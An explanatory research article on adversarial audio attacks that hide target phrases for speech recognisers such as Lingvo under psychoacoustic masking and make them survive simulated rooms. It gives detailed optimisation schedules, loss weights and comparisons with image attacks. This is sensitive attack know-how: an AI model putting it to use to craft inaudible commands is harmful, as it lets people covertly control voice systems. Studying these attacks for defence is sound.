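Stage one sets α to zero and runs for 1,000 iterations. The perturbation starts at zero. At each iteration, the optimiser moves its samples up or down according to the sign of the gradient, then clips any that exceed the bound ε, which starts at 2,000. Such values are for 16-bit audio, whose samples go up to 32,767, according to the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that reimplements the attack. The initial bound is therefore about 6% of full scale. Every ten iterations, the attack checks the transcript. If it matches the target, the attack lowers ε to the perturbation's current peak, if that is lower, and then reduces it by 20%. After ten successful checks, ε is about 215 or less.

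Stage two starts from the perturbation found in stage one and runs for 4,000 iterations. Qin and colleagues start with a small perturbation because they found it difficult to push a large one below the masking threshold while keeping the target phrase. Stage two removes the bound ε, because a cap on individual samples would prevent the optimiser from making larger changes where loud speech can hide them. Only the masking loss then restrains the perturbation. The optimiser also takes much smaller steps, with a learning rate of 1 instead of 100, reduced to 0.1 after 3,000 iterations.

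The weight α begins at 0.05 and adapts to the attack's progress:

- every 20 iterations, if Lingvo outputs the exact target phrase, α rises by 20%;
- every 50 iterations, if it does not, α falls by 20%.

A fixed weight α would be hard for the attacker to choose in advance. If α is too small, the perturbation stays audible, and if it is too large, the recognizer no longer transcribes the target phrase. The right value also differs between recordings, since a noisy clip with few pauses can hide more than a clean one. The adaptive rule therefore adjusts α separately for each recording, raising it while the attack succeeds and lowering it when the attack fails, so that the target phrase can recover.

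The checks are uneven to give the optimiser time to recover the target phrase after α increases. The increase changes the balance between the two losses, so the next few updates may make the perturbation quieter but lose the phrase. This failure is often temporary, because the objective still includes the loss for the target phrase, which moves the transcript back towards it. Lowering α at once would undo the reduction in audibility before it was clear whether the phrase could be recovered. With these settings, α doubles after about 76 iterations of unbroken success but halves only after about 155 iterations of unbroken failure.

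A demonstration notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox shows the change of objective on an open version of DeepSpeech. It uses different settings from the original, including an initial α of 1.2, and two very easy targets, changing "the university" to "the universal" and "again again" to "gain gain". The loss is about 23 at the end of the first stage. Adding the masking loss raises it to 888, but it falls below 10 within 90 iterations and levels off near 1.4 after about 300. Both final clips are transcribed as their target phrases. The totals from the two stages are not directly comparable because the objective changes, but the jump and rapid fall indicate that the first-stage perturbation was well above the masking threshold and that refinement quickly removed most of the excess.

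### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial examples with hidden perturbations from LibriSpeech recordings, each with a different target sentence. All 1,000 worked when supplied as audio files, so hiding the perturbation did not lower the success rate under these conditions.

For the listening study, Qin and colleagues picked 100 of the examples at random and made a second version of each with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using the same target phrase. This attack also succeeded every time. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each person one of three 20-question tests. The listeners wore headphones, could replay the clips, and did not know the purpose of the study. The researchers excluded three people who got questions with obvious answers wrong.

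| Test | Original recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Refined example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the altered clip | – | 82% | 66% |

Qin and colleagues consider the single-clip test the most realistic, because the victim of an attack would not have the original for comparison. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but this does not show that there is no difference. If the listeners and clips were evenly divided, each of the three kinds of clip received fewer than 200 judgements, and a study that small would usually fail to detect a real difference of four percentage points.

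In the paired tests, listeners who heard the original and the refined version together picked the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about a third of the pairs. The same calculation for Carlini and Wagner's attack gives nearly two thirds. In direct comparisons, listeners preferred the refined version to Carlini and Wagner's version 83% of the time, about as often as they preferred the original to it.

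In the test that asked whether two clips were identical, the refined examples scored within nine points of pairs that really were identical. Hearing 20 clips in a row may have made the listeners slightly more alert than ordinary users, since they were about 3% better at spotting adversarial examples in the second half of a test than in the first. The refined examples are therefore not quite indistinguishable from the originals, but they give a listener little reason to be suspicious.

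The full procedure hides the perturbation much better than the baseline, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the masking loss and how much from the longer schedule. The baseline, Carlini and Wagner's attack, is close to stage one, while the refined examples also had 4,000 further iterations with much finer steps. Qin and colleagues did not test a version that used those iterations to lower ε further, or one that applied the masking loss from the start.

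### From the file to the room

However, none of the hidden examples worked in simulated rooms. Lingvo could still transcribe speech despite the echoes, with a word error rate of about 15% on ordinary recordings in the same rooms.

Carlini and Wagner's examples also scored 0%. By this measure, the first step had left no robustness to lose, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the perturbation made it more fragile. The refinement stage could not have added robustness, because both stages compute the loss on the exact file, without echoes, and the adaptive weight α removes any safety margin that appears. Each time Lingvo transcribes the target phrase, α rises and the optimiser sacrifices some of Lingvo's confidence in the phrase to hide the perturbation better.

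## How does refinement make the perturbation survive a room?

Qin and colleagues make a perturbation robust by including simulated room echoes in the loss. At each iteration, they simulate playing x + δ in a random room, feed the result to Lingvo, and adjust δ so that Lingvo outputs the target phrase. Once the perturbation works in many simulated rooms, they use the masking loss to make it harder to hear, which also makes it somewhat less robust.

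### Simulating the echoes

An echo off a wall reaches a microphone as if it came from a second loudspeaker behind the wall, where a mirror would show the first one. The image-source method, which Allen and Berkley published in 1979, replaces the surfaces of a room with these imaginary loudspeakers, called images. In a rectangular room, the first six images are reflections in the four walls, the floor and the ceiling, as *Open-loop multi-channel inversion of room impulse response* (2011) explains. Images of those images represent sound that bounces more than once. Modelling up to three bounces takes 62 images, and modelling up to ten takes 1,560.

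Each image adds one delayed, weakened click to the room impulse response. Scheibler, Bezzam and Dokmanić (2017), in *Pyroomacoustics*, which describes the open-source simulator that Qin and colleagues cite, give the response at sample n as

r(n) = Σ_s (1 − a)^g(s) / (4π d(s)) · click(n − F · d(s) / c).

The sum runs over the real loudspeaker and all its images. For each one, d(s) is its distance from the microphone and g(s) is the number of bounces. The constant a is the fraction of sound that a surface absorbs, F is the number of samples per second, and c is the speed of sound.

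Suppose the floor is the only reflecting surface, with a = 0.3, and the loudspeaker and microphone are 2 metres apart, each 1 metre above it. The echo travels 2.83 metres and arrives 39 samples after the direct sound, at half its amplitude. The two sounds reinforce each other at some frequencies and partly cancel at others. This one echo raises the level at 1,200 Hz by about 3 dB and lowers it at 1,000 Hz by about 4 dB. A real room has many more echoes, so its response is even more uneven.

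The simulation assumes that a surface absorbs all frequencies equally, and it is accurate only for wavelengths that are small compared with the surfaces. At 100 Hz the wavelength is 3.4 metres, about the length of a wall in a small office. The 2017 version also assumed that loudspeakers emit sound equally in all directions and that microphones pick it up equally from all directions. Scheibler and colleagues considered adding directional loudspeakers and microphones critical for making simulations match experiments.

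Qin and colleagues drew 1,000 random rooms to compute the perturbations and another 100 to test them. The rooms differed in dimensions, reverberation time, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. The attacker does not know the room in advance but does know the distribution it comes from. The test rooms come from the same distribution, which makes the test favourable to the attacker.

### Averaging over random rooms

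Write t for playback in one room, so that t(x) is the recording x convolved with that room's impulse response, and write T for the distribution of rooms. The attack then solves

minimise E_{t∼T} [ loss(f(t(x + δ)), target) ], subject to max |δ| < ε,

where E stands for the average over rooms drawn from T. This is expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it to make altered images and objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. They printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern made the classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

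Qin and colleagues estimate this average from one random room per step, but that room's gradient may point in a poor direction for the others. Using more rooms per step gives a steadier direction but requires more computation. Protopopov summed the loss over more than 700 simulated rooms at every iteration, so each step required more than 700 runs of the recogniser. The basic method is still standard. *GhostPrefix* (2026) uses random room responses, noise and other playback distortions to train an adversarial sound that is played before someone's speech.

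Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger perturbation, and that the optimisation gives no guarantee for distortions outside the chosen range. Both limits apply equally to rooms. An attacker who prepares for every kind of room therefore needs a more audible perturbation.

### From two steps to four passes

The robust attack has two passes. The first resembles stage one of the hiding attack, with echoes added. The bound ε again shrinks as the attack succeeds, but success now means that Lingvo outputs the target phrase in a single random room. Because this test is lenient, ε may become too small for the attack to work in most other rooms.

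So the second pass loosens the bound ε by a fixed amount Δ, either 300 or 400 on the 16-bit scale, and keeps it there. Even the smaller Δ is larger than the whole bound of about 215 that the hiding attack reaches after ten successful checks. The optimiser now takes steps a tenth as large, and the attack counts as successful only if the target phrase appears in all ten randomly chosen rooms.

A perturbation can pass this test once without working in nearly every room. One that works in 63% of rooms has about a 1% chance of passing with ten random rooms. Qin and colleagues draw ten new rooms at each of the 4,000 iterations, so such a perturbation would pass about 40 times by luck.

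To hide the robust perturbation, they start from it and add the masking loss:

minimise E_{t∼T} [ ℓ_net(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ).

As in the hiding attack, refinement drops the bound ε and adapts α. But Qin and colleagues now have to balance audibility against success in many rooms instead of on one file, which they do in two more passes with different standards.

The third pass prioritises hiding the perturbation. The weight α starts at 0.01 and doubles if the attack succeeds in four of ten random rooms. Otherwise it halves every 50 iterations. Doubling α pushes the perturbation to become quieter, even if it still fails in six of the ten rooms. The paper describes α as "increased by 2" and "decreased by 0.5", which must mean multiplication, since subtracting 0.5 from 0.01 would give a negative weight.

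The fourth pass favours robustness. It resets α, the weight on the penalty for audible sound, from its previous starting value of 0.01 to 0.00005, so the optimiser works almost entirely on producing the target phrase. α then rises by 20% at a time, but only when the attack succeeds in eight of ten rooms. Returning to 0.01 would take 30 increases.

| Pass | Loss | Iterations | Learning rate | Control on size | Rooms needed for success |
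|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target phrase, random rooms | 2,000 | 50 | ε shrinks from 2,000 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Target phrase, random rooms | 4,000 | 5 | ε fixed, Δ above its value after pass 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | Target phrase, random rooms, plus masking | 4,000 | 1 | α from 0.01 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | Target phrase, random rooms, plus masking | 6,000 | 1.5 | α from 0.00005 | 8 of 10 |

The "two-step" method therefore takes four passes and 16,000 iterations, compared with 5,000 for hiding alone. The loss includes the target phrase and the random rooms throughout. It changes only once, between the second and third passes, when the masking loss is added for the last 10,000 iterations. From then on, the optimiser works on all three requirements together, as an integrated optimisation does from the start.

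The separation is therefore mainly one of schedule. Passes three and four minimise the same formula with different weights, step sizes and tests for success. They differ from integrated optimisation because they start with a perturbation that already survives many rooms, and because the emphasis moves from robustness to hiding and back. Qin and colleagues do not report how the examples performed after the third pass, so their results cannot show how much robustness the fourth restored.

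### Masking on the clean recording

The combined loss computes the target-phrase term on the perturbed recording as it sounds in a room, t(x + δ), but computes the masking term on the recording x and the perturbation δ without the room's effects. A person in the room hears t(x) and t(δ), so the perturbation is inaudible only if t(δ) stays below the masking threshold of t(x). Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, measured the size of their changes after the distortion because they wanted to limit what a viewer would see.

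Qin and colleagues used the clean threshold for convenience, because they can compute it once, before optimisation begins, whereas the threshold in a room is different for every room. They also argue that using either threshold has a similar effect. By the convolution theorem, convolving a sound with an impulse response multiplies the sound's spectrum by the response's spectrum at each frequency. The room therefore amplifies or weakens the speech and the perturbation equally at each frequency. If the perturbation is 20 dB below the speech at 1,200 Hz in the file, it will also be 20 dB below the speech at that frequency in the room.

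They conclude that the room only multiplies the perturbation's excess over the threshold by the room's response. In terms of power, the multiplier is never negative, so a hidden component would stay hidden. But this requires the threshold to scale with the room's gain at the same frequency, which it doesn't do exactly.

The threshold includes the threshold in quiet, which is a property of human hearing and doesn't change with the room. If the perturbation has a level of 2 dB at 1,200 Hz during a pause in the speech, it is inaudible according to the model, because the threshold in quiet at that frequency is 2.7 dB. The floor echo in the earlier example raises the perturbation to about 5 dB, which a listener might hear. This also depends on the playback volume, which the attacker has to guess in any case.

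Masking also spreads across frequencies, and a room may change the levels of the masker and the sound it hides by different amounts. In the earlier example, a 70 dB masker at 1,000 Hz puts the threshold at 1,200 Hz at 42.7 dB, so a 40 dB perturbation there is hidden in the file. In the example room, the masker loses 4 dB and the perturbation gains 3 dB. The threshold drops more than the masker does, to 36.8 dB, because masking from a quieter sound spreads less far into higher frequencies. The perturbation, now at 43 dB, is about 6 dB above the threshold.

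In another room the unevenness may have the opposite effect and hide the perturbation better, but a listener in the first room can still hear the noise and may become suspicious.

The theorem is also exact only for whole recordings, while the masking model works on windows of 128 milliseconds. Echoes delayed by more than that carry sound from one window into another. Qin and colleagues argue that most of the energy in a room response falls within one window, which is reasonable for ordinary rooms. If the sound decays evenly and takes half a second to fall by 60 dB, only about 3% of the energy arrives after 128 milliseconds. In a more reverberant room, where the same fall takes a second, the share is about 17%.

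A threshold computed from t(x), however, would describe what someone would hear at the microphone, because the simulated response is for that position. The person who might notice the noise is usually elsewhere in the room, where the echoes differ. The clean recording is a defensible compromise for an attacker who knows neither the room nor the listener's position.

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, required the perturbation to stay below the masking threshold after the room had changed it. They attacked neural networks that remove background noise from speech, and tried to make the output unintelligible instead of producing a chosen phrase. Without a room, they could enforce the threshold after each step by turning down every component that exceeded it. A room made this harder because they had to find a δ whose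 echoing version stayed below the threshold, and a room response generally has no exact inverse. They either approximated an inverse or ran a second gradient descent inside the first until nothing exceeded the threshold.

This worked in simulation on three of the four networks, but only after Schwarzer and colleagues reduced their safety margin. They normally kept the perturbation 12 dB below the calculated threshold to be cautious. In the simulated rooms they kept it only 6 dB below, and slight crackling became audible. One attack failed to converge within three hours. Their experience supports Qin and colleagues' claim that the clean threshold is much easier to work with. It does not show how much more audible the perturbation becomes with the clean threshold, because they did not run the same attack with one. Each of their attacks also dealt with only one known room response, while Qin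 and colleagues had to account for a thousand.

### Results in simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. In the test rooms, Lingvo output the exact target phrase in 62.96% of trials with Δ = 300 and 64.64% with Δ = 400, while the word error rate fell from 14.45% to 13.83%. The researchers write that a larger bound can always improve robustness further, but in this test, raising the extra allowance Δ by a third increased the success rate by less than two percentage points.

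They then hid the Δ = 300 examples and ran the three listening tests from their first study again.

| | Original recording | Robust | Robust and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transcript in simulated rooms | 31.37% | 62.96% | 49.65% |
| Word error rate in simulated rooms | 15.42% | 14.45% | 22.98% |
| Heard noise in a single clip | 6% | 100% | 83% |
| Judged different from the original | – | 95% | 71% |
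| Picked the original as more natural than the altered clip | – | 97% | 89% |

Lingvo's transcripts of the original recordings matched the speaker's words in fewer than a third of trials. In the same rooms, the robust attack made it output the target phrase twice as often. The optimiser had tuned the perturbation to this recogniser and this kind of room, whereas the audiobook readers had not adapted their speech to either.

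Although the success rates are far apart, the word error rates are almost equal. If the sentences are of similar length, the failed trials account for the difference. Lingvo got about 22% of the words wrong when it mistranscribed an original recording, compared with about 39% when a robust attack failed and about 46% when the hidden version failed. Speech degrades gradually in a bad room, losing a word here and there, whereas the target phrase tends to come through either intact or badly garbled.

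Hiding the perturbation lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, and possibly more. Only 81% of the robust examples became much less perceptible while remaining robust. The other 19% did not pass the test of eight rooms at any iteration of the fourth pass. They must have been very fragile, because an example that works in half of all rooms would pass such a test about once in 18 attempts, and this pass has 6,000 iterations. Qin and colleagues' wording suggests that the success rate of 49.65% covers only the 81%. If so, counting the rest as failures would lower it to about 40%.

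In the single-clip test, listeners reported noise in the robust examples every time, and still did 83% of the time after hiding. In a direct comparison, they thought the hidden version had less distortion than the robust one 91% of the time, so the masking loss made a clear difference but didn't make the perturbation hard to notice. In the first study, listeners reported noise only 23% of the time in examples hidden without regard to rooms, even though they reported noise in clean clips more often than listeners in the later test did.

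The masking loss could leave so much audible noise because it is a penalty, not a limit. The optimiser can exceed the threshold wherever doing so improves the target phrase enough to outweigh the penalty, and the fourth pass deliberately made that penalty small. The clean-recording shortcut may also have contributed, but this can't be determined from the study because Qin and colleagues do not specify whether listeners heard the clips with or without simulated echoes. They point out that nobody had made a completely imperceptible physical attack on images either, and that such attacks needed more than 16 times as much distortion as purely digital ones.

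### Real rooms

Qin and colleagues write that their robust examples "do not play fully over-the-air", and all their success rates come from the simulator. Convolution with a room response can model echoes, and a response recorded in a real room also captures how strongly the loudspeaker and microphone reproduce each frequency. But convolution is linear, so doubling the input exactly doubles the output. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that no such response includes distortion from nonlinear equipment, automatic volume control or audio compression. Ettenhofer and colleagues' simulation adds background noise and a random shift in where the recogniser's windows begin.

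An incomplete simulation can still help. *Imperio* (2019) also optimised over room impulse responses, and its adversarial examples for Kaldi worked over the air without prior knowledge of the room. Kaldi is a different kind of recogniser from Lingvo, so *Imperio*'s success does not explain why Qin and colleagues' examples failed. In Protopopov's playback tests on a newer recogniser, removing the simulated rooms from the best attack cut its success rate from 40% to zero.

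## Why not optimise everything at once?

By the end of the robust attack, Qin and colleagues were minimising a single loss that covered the target phrase, random rooms and masking. An attacker could in principle use that loss from the first iteration and skip the earlier passes. But when Qin and colleagues developed the hiding attack, they found the masking loss hard to minimise unless something else limited the size of the perturbation. They give no figures, but their reason is that it is very hard to fool the recogniser and push a large perturbation below the masking threshold at the same time.

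### How the masking loss swamps the target phrase

The version of their masking loss that compares powers penalises loud components very heavily. In the earlier example, the masking threshold at 1,200 Hz was 42.7 dB. If the perturbation there is at 72.7 dB, it is 30 dB above the threshold, a factor of 1,000 in power. The excess is therefore 999 times the threshold, or about 18.6 million in the units of the loss. Averaging over 1,025 frequencies reduces this to about 18,000, and the starting weight α of 0.05 reduces it to about 900. For comparison, the target-phrase loss in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's demonstration on DeepSpeech was about 23 at the end of the first stage.

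With losses this unequal, the gradient points almost entirely towards making the loud component quieter, whether or not the recogniser needs that component to output the phrase. Adam, the optimiser Qin and colleagues used, doesn't fix this. It rescales each audio sample's gradient according to that gradient's recent size, which corrects a total gradient that is too large or too small, but one loss can still outweigh the other within that total.

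The decibel version has nearly the opposite fault. Its slope is inversely proportional to the component's amplitude, so it pushes a component 30 dB above the threshold only about one thirtieth as strongly as one just above it. It therefore has the least effect on the loudest components, which a listener is most likely to notice.

A first step that shrinks the perturbation eases both problems. Ten successful checks lower the bound ε from 2,000 to about 215. If every component shrank in proportion, each would lose about 19 dB, and the component at 72.7 dB would end up about 11 dB above the threshold. In the power version, its excess would fall from 999 times the threshold to about 10 times.

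This explains why a large perturbation is hard to hide, but not why the attack has to start with one. The masking loss is zero at δ = 0, so an optimiser that took small enough steps would start with an inaudible perturbation and be penalised only when components crossed the threshold. The first stage's steps are far too large for that, because each one changes the samples by 100 on the 16-bit scale, which is probably well above the threshold in any pause. An attacker could also keep the bound ε and the masking loss in the same loop. Qin and colleagues used no such bound when they encountered the difficulty they describe.

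### Two attempts at a joint loss

Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) report a similar failure in *Disappeared Command*. They attacked a Mandarin model built with Kaldi, using the same formula of a target-phrase loss plus α times a second loss. The optimiser usually reduced only one of the losses or neither, and they suggest that the search space may have been too large. They then adopted Qin and colleagues' two stages.

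This is weaker evidence for staging than it first appears. The second loss penalised the size of the perturbation, not its excess over a masking threshold, because Xu and colleagues built the perturbation from silence and only afterwards searched for music to cover it. They also chose the weight α from prior experience. A badly chosen weight would also make one loss fall while the other did not, and they publish no measurements that could distinguish the two explanations. Their solution does not follow Qin and colleagues' reasoning about size either. Xu and colleagues keep a loose bound throughout the first stage because that produces the target phrase sooner.

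A joint loop with a masking loss can run without failing. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation that could be added to many different recordings to spoil the transcript and make a speaker-identification system name a chosen person. Their loss had one term for each goal and one for masking, and a fixed bound ε limited the perturbation. The attack spoiled every test transcript from Whisper, counting a transcript as spoiled if its character error rate was at least 50%.

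But the masking term had very little effect. The perturbation had about five times the power of the speech, and an automatic quality score rated the result 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the masking loss changed the score to 1.625 and the success rate against speech recognisers from 85.6% to 86.0%. When Sun and colleagues gave masking more weight, quality improved but the success rate dropped sharply. Each recording has its own masking threshold, so a perturbation for many recordings is harder to hide than one for a single recording. These figures therefore don't show how well a joint loss would have worked for Qin and colleagues.

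### Choosing the weight and keeping a success

Staging also has practical advantages. One concerns α, whose best value depends on the recording. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) measured this kind of variation for images in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. They ran Carlini and Wagner's image attack on handwritten digits and found that the best weight on the misclassification loss ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across digits, a factor of about 65,000. Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation with up to nine different weights.

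The adaptive rule for α avoids these repetitions, but it works best once the attack has succeeded. Until the target phrase first appears, the rule can only lower α. It does so by 20% every 50 iterations, so reducing α by a factor of 1,000 takes about 1,550 iterations. Starting α at zero, as Protopopov does, avoids this delay but effectively restores a separate first step.

Using two stages also gives the attacker a working example to fall back on if the refined audio is no longer transcribed as the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss required such an example, but with a masking loss it is only convenient, because a single loop can save each successful version and return the quietest.

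Having a successful perturbation to fall back on does not guarantee finding a quiet one that works, either. *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier two-stage attack on DeepSpeech that also used one perturbation for many recordings. The first stage did not penalise the perturbation's size and succeeded about 99% of the time. The second stage penalised its peak, and average success fell to 54%.

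*CommanderUAP* uses two different stages. The first computes a perturbation that makes Kaldi treat the original speech as noise, and the second adds a perturbation that produces the command. An optimiser that steadily shrinks the perturbation was useful in the first stage, but using it in both lowered the success rate by about 40%. Qin and colleagues' form of masking hid the perturbation very well but greatly weakened the attack. These results suggest that relaxing the limits on the perturbation helps while the optimiser is producing the target phrase, but they come from attacks that had to work on many recordings at once.

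### An illustration with two frequency bands

A small invented example helps to separate what the schedule causes from what it can't change. Suppose that a perturbation has only two parts, with strength a in one frequency band and b in another. The recogniser outputs the target phrase if

a + 4b ≥ 1,

so it is four times as sensitive to b. The speech hides a up to a strength of 1, but hides b only up to 0.05.

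The smallest successful perturbation, measured by a² + b², has a = 0.059 and b = 0.235. It relies mainly on the band where the recogniser is most sensitive, and is audible there. Refinement has to lower b to 0.05 and raise a to compensate. The nearest perturbation that is both successful and inaudible has a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, and is about 10 dB stronger overall.

Suppose a room halves the strength of band a. The smallest perturbation then scores 0.97, just short of success, but the refined one scores only 0.6. In a room that halves band b instead, the smallest perturbation scores 0.53 and the refined one 0.9. Refinement therefore makes success depend on a different band, but it doesn't make the perturbation more fragile in every room.

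| Perturbation (a, b) | Audible? | Score as a file | Score if a room halves a | Score if a room halves b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (0.059, 0.235) | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Refined (0.8, 0.05) | No | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Both bands at the masking limit (1, 0.05) | No | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Strong enough for both rooms (1, 0.125) | Yes | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The refined perturbation stops at (0.8, 0.05) because both conditions already hold there and the loss doesn't reward going further. An attacker could inaudibly raise a to 1, which would be enough for the attack to succeed in the room that halves b. The refined perturbation fails in that room because refinement stayed close to its starting point and left some of the available masking unused. Including the room in the loss would correct this.

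In the room that halves a, the same change raises the score only from 0.6 to 0.7. With a at its limit, success requires b = 0.125, which is two and a half times the largest b that the speech can mask. No perturbation in this example is both inaudible and successful in that room, so no order of optimisation can produce one.

### When the order matters

Two-step and joint optimisation reach the same perturbation in this example. A joint loop starting at zero would mostly raise b at first, since the recogniser is more sensitive to it. When b reached 0.05, a strong enough masking penalty would keep it there, and a would rise until the phrase appeared at (0.8, 0.05). The problem is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two acceptable perturbations passes only through acceptable ones. For a convex loss, gradient descent with suitable steps reaches the same minimum value from any starting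 point, although if several perturbations share that value, the starting point can determine which one it finds. Badly matched scales may make the descent very slow, but they do not change the minimum.

A real recogniser is not convex. Suppose the recogniser in the example also outputs the phrase whenever the strength c in a third band is at least 0.9, that the speech hides c up to 1, and that both rooms leave c unchanged. A perturbation with c = 0.9 alone would then be inaudible and survive both rooms. Refinement starting from (0.059, 0.235) would not find it, because a small change in c there does not affect the output, so the gradient does not favour increasing c. The joint loop starting at zero could miss it for the same reason. The order can therefore matter when the recogniser is not convex, but an attacker cannot tell from non-convexity alone which order is better.

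The case for staging therefore rests on non-convexity, mismatched scales and a limited number of iterations. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) makes a similar case for attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can cause a mistake by lowering the probability of the true label or raising that of the strongest wrong one. The paper argues that methods that pursue both directly tend to get stuck in local optima, where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. It splits the optimisation into stages instead. A later version, *SDM* (2026), keeps the same two directions. But both directions help fool the classifier, so this work doesn't test whether an attacker should postpone hiding the perturbation.

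### Image attacks that alternate between goals

Some image attacks separate success from distortion without giving each a long stage of its own. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues' method, called DDN, dispenses with the penalty weight. At each iteration it does three things:

1. It takes a step of fixed length in the direction that makes misclassification more likely.
2. It lowers the permitted size of the perturbation by 5% if the current image already fools the classifier, and raises it by 5% otherwise.
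3. It rescales the perturbation to exactly that size.

Because the step has a fixed length, the scale of the classification loss no longer matters. The perturbation repeatedly crosses the decision boundary, and the attack keeps the smallest successful version. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 iterations of DDN took less than ten minutes and gave a mean perturbation size of 0.38, with 99.6% success. Carlini and Wagner's joint attack took more than 35 hours and gave a mean size of 0.47. On handwritten digits, the joint attack's perturbations were about 4% smaller than DDN's, but it needed about 54,000 gradient computations instead of 100.

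Rescaling works for a simple measure of size, but it can't move a perturbation to where people are less likely to notice it. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) replaces rescaling with a second kind of gradient step. If the image does not yet fool the classifier, the paper's PerC-AL attack takes a step towards misclassification. If it does, the attack takes a step that reduces the colour difference a person would perceive. Alternating between these steps gave an average colour difference of 57.1 after 1,000 iterations. A joint version, which added the colour difference to the loss, gave 67.8 with up to nine runs of 1,000 iterations each.

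As with auditory masking, the hidden perturbations were larger by the ordinary measure, at 1.13 against 0.82 for DDN. They also survived image compression better than DDN's in a test with high-confidence examples. Similarly, in the room that halves band b, the larger, better-hidden perturbation has the advantage.

But a later comparison favours joint optimisation. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, measured the same kind of colour difference on ImageNet. The median was 3.42 for PerC-AL, 1.39 for a joint attack that searches for its penalty weight, and 0.63 for their own joint attack, ALMA. They also found that PerC-AL's original code computed the colour difference and its gradients incorrectly. This error may explain much of PerC-AL's poor result and casts doubt on the 2019 finding that alternating was better.

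ALMA minimises the perceived difference plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. The weight on that penalty rises while the attack fails and falls while it succeeds. Qin and colleagues' α moves the opposite way because it is a weight on audibility. The standard version of ALMA's method, the augmented Lagrangian, nearly finishes one optimisation before changing the weight and starting the next. That was too slow, so Rony, Granger and colleagues updated the weight and the perturbation together at every iteration. This made the weight fluctuate, so they smoothed it with a running average. For one handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

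Even this joint loop partly resembles the two-step approach. ALMA holds the step size constant until it finds an image that fools the classifier, then gradually lowers the step size to a hundredth of its initial value while refining the perturbation. All three image attacks adjust frequently in response to success or failure, rather than ignoring one goal for a long period.

It isn't clear how well alternating would carry over to speech. An attack on an image classifier only has to change one label, which may take a few steps, so PerC-AL can soon begin to alternate. An attack on a speech recogniser has to make it output a whole phrase exactly, and Carlini and Wagner allowed thousands of iterations for that. Under PerC-AL's rule, every iteration before the first exact match would go only towards producing the phrase, so on a difficult recording the alternating attack would turn into a two-step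 one.

### Conflicting gradients

Two losses can interfere with each other because their scales differ or because their gradients point in opposing directions. Changing α only helps with the scales. For opposing directions, researchers have borrowed a method called PCGrad from the training of networks that perform several tasks. If the gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, it replaces g₁ with

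g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which removes the part of g₁ that works against g₂. It then adjusts g₂ in the same way and adds the results.

In the two-band example, the target phrase pushes the perturbation in the direction (1, 4), and masking pushes it in the direction (0, −1) when b is audible. Their sum is (1, 3), which still makes b louder. Projection changes the phrase's direction to (1, 0) and masking's to about (0.24, −0.06). The new sum, about (1.24, −0.06), raises a and slightly lowers b, as refinement must.

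Projection has substantially improved some attacks. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a patch that disrupts a robot-control model over several steps of its computation. When the patch targeted five steps, adding up the gradients gave a success rate of 77%, and PCGrad raised it to 100%. With ten steps, the gradients conflicted more, and PCGrad raised success only from 14.9% to 30.9%. However, *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026), on protecting images from several generative models at once, argues that such models may be too different for any adjustment of pixel gradients to reconcile, so that the optimiser reaches an inefficient compromise.

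Other work finds that goals do not always conflict. *MOS-Attack* (2025) searches for loss functions that reinforce one another and builds a strong attack from only three of them, although all of its losses are different ways of fooling the same classifier. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that when an attack targets several models, gradients that differ too much conflict, while gradients that are too similar make the attack less varied.

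For audio, Sun, Jin and colleagues found that the gradients of their two recognition goals were almost perpendicular, and concluded that the goals do not inherently conflict. This conclusion is reasonable for small steps, but two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and one second of audio has 16,000 samples. Both goals also share one limit on the perturbation's size. The measurement did not include the masking loss, so it does not show how strongly hiding a perturbation conflicts with producing the phrase.

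Projection also can't help once every useful change is audible. At (1, 0.05), both bands are at their masking limits. In the room that halves a, the phrase's score is still too low, and any change that raises it pushes at least one band above its limit.

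## What does hiding cost when the sound is really played?

Hiding the perturbation lowered the success rate in Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms. Two research groups have measured this effect with real loudspeakers, each running its attack with and without hiding the perturbation. One group hid the perturbation in the last stage of its attack, while the other applied hearing thresholds at every step.

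### Why distance breaks the attack

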